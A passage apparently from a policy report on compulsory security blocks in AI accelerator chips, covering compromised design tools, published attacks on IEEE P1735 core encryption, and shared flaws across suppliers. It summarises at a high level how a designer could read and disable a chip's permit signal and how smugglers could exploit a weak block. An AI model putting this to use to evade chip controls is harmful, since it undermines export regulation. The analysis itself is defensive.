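The best-known demonstration involves ordinary software. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code) that secretly added a back door to the program that checks passwords. The compiler also added this behavior to new versions of itself, so nobody could find the trick by reading either program's source code.

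Researchers have since applied the idea to chips. *CAD-Base* (Basu et al., 2019) goes through the design flow and describes what a compromised tool could do at each stage. *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis* (Pilato et al., 2019) shows how a tool that generates RTL could add logic that wears out a chip, drains its battery or weakens its encryption. No commercial EDA vendor is publicly known to have done any of this deliberately.

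An equivalence checker would normally expose a circuit added by the design tool, but a compulsory block makes that check less useful. If the tool inserts the block at synthesis, the checker will report a difference in every design, and engineers will learn to expect it. They could then miss a second, malicious circuit among the expected differences.

The best defense against hidden additions is to publish the block's design. A checker can then subtract the gates the tool should add and report anything left over. The customer could also synthesize the published RTL with another vendor's program and prove that the two versions behave identically. David Wheeler developed a similar defense against Thompson's attack, using a second, independent compiler to help check the first. Such comparisons work unless someone has compromised both tools in the same way.

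However, the strongest protection against a reluctant designer conflicts with openness, because the foundry adds a finished layout that the designer never sees. An independent laboratory could inspect the layout for the designer, but a buyer who distrusts the vendor's government may also distrust the laboratory.

As a compromise, a vendor could send encrypted source code, which is meant to let design tools process the core without letting customers read or change it. Vendors commonly do this under an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard, P1735. The vendor encrypts the core with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only approved tools can recover it. The tool decrypts the core internally and uses it without showing the source code to the customer.

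In *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice* (2017), Chhotaray and colleagues at the University of Florida described serious flaws they had found in the standard. They made small changes to encrypted files, loaded them into a commercial design tool and noted which errors it reported. One attack uses padding, the filler at the end of an encrypted message. If the tool reports whether the padding is valid, the attacker can tell whether they have guessed a hidden byte correctly. Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding 16 bytes takes at most 4,096 guesses, whereas guessing the key directly would be infeasible.

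The researchers recovered the complete text of encrypted cores without the key. They also altered a core while it stayed encrypted. In their example, the altered encryption circuit works correctly on every input except one chosen by the attacker, which makes it output its secret key. The tool accepted the altered file as valid. They warned that simple fixes to the standard would not stop all of their attacks.

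A reluctant designer could use the first of these results to read the security block and find its permit signal, and the second to disable it. An outsider who intercepted the file could plant a flaw in a block that still appeared to come from the vendor. Encryption under the 2014 version of the standard, which the researchers attacked, is therefore not enough to protect a compulsory block. A regulator would have to require a digital signature over the whole file, which makes any change detectable, and confirm that current tools no longer leak information through their errors.

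### One flaw in many chips

A mistake in a shared block can also affect chips from several companies. If attackers find a way to fool the block, smugglers or unlicensed users can evade the rules on every chip that contains it. If the block wrongly refuses permission, lawful data centers that use those chips stop working.

Official security evaluations can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that security chips from the German company Infineon, which had passed such evaluations, had generated predictable encryption keys for about five years. An attacker could calculate some of the private keys from the public ones. Estonia, whose national identity cards used the chips, suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders installed an update.

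Estonia could repair its cards because they supported another type of key, but a fault in permanent memory is harder to repair. In 2018 hackers published a flaw in the start-up program of NVIDIA's Tegra chip, which Nintendo used in its Switch console. The flaw let owners run any software they liked, and Nintendo could fix it only in consoles it had not yet made. The attackers were the devices' owners, as they would be under a usage licence. Caliptra's start-up program is also permanent, so every chip that adopted the reference design would share any flaw in it.

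Using several suppliers limits some of the damage. Assume for illustration that each supplier's block has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, that the flaws are independent and that three suppliers share the market equally:

| | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one block has a flaw | 5% | 14.3% |
| Chance that every chip has a flawed block | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Average share of chips affected | 5% | 5% |

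Having three suppliers makes it very unlikely that a fault would stop all chips by mistake, but it increases the risk from faults that let users evade the rules, because smugglers need only one weak type and would buy that one. Market shares are also very unequal. If NVIDIA used one block in all its accelerators, a flaw in that block would affect about 65% of the computing power in the shipment figures used earlier, however many other suppliers existed.

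Open review should lower the chance of a flaw but can't eliminate it, and attackers can study the published design too. The remaining defense is to keep the permanent part of the block as small as possible and make the rest updatable, as the flexHEG guarantee processor would. Whoever signs the updates can then change what the block does, so customers would again have to decide whether to trust the key holders. The embedded off-switch avoids updates, but if someone stole its signing key, the regulator could not move chips already sold to a new key.
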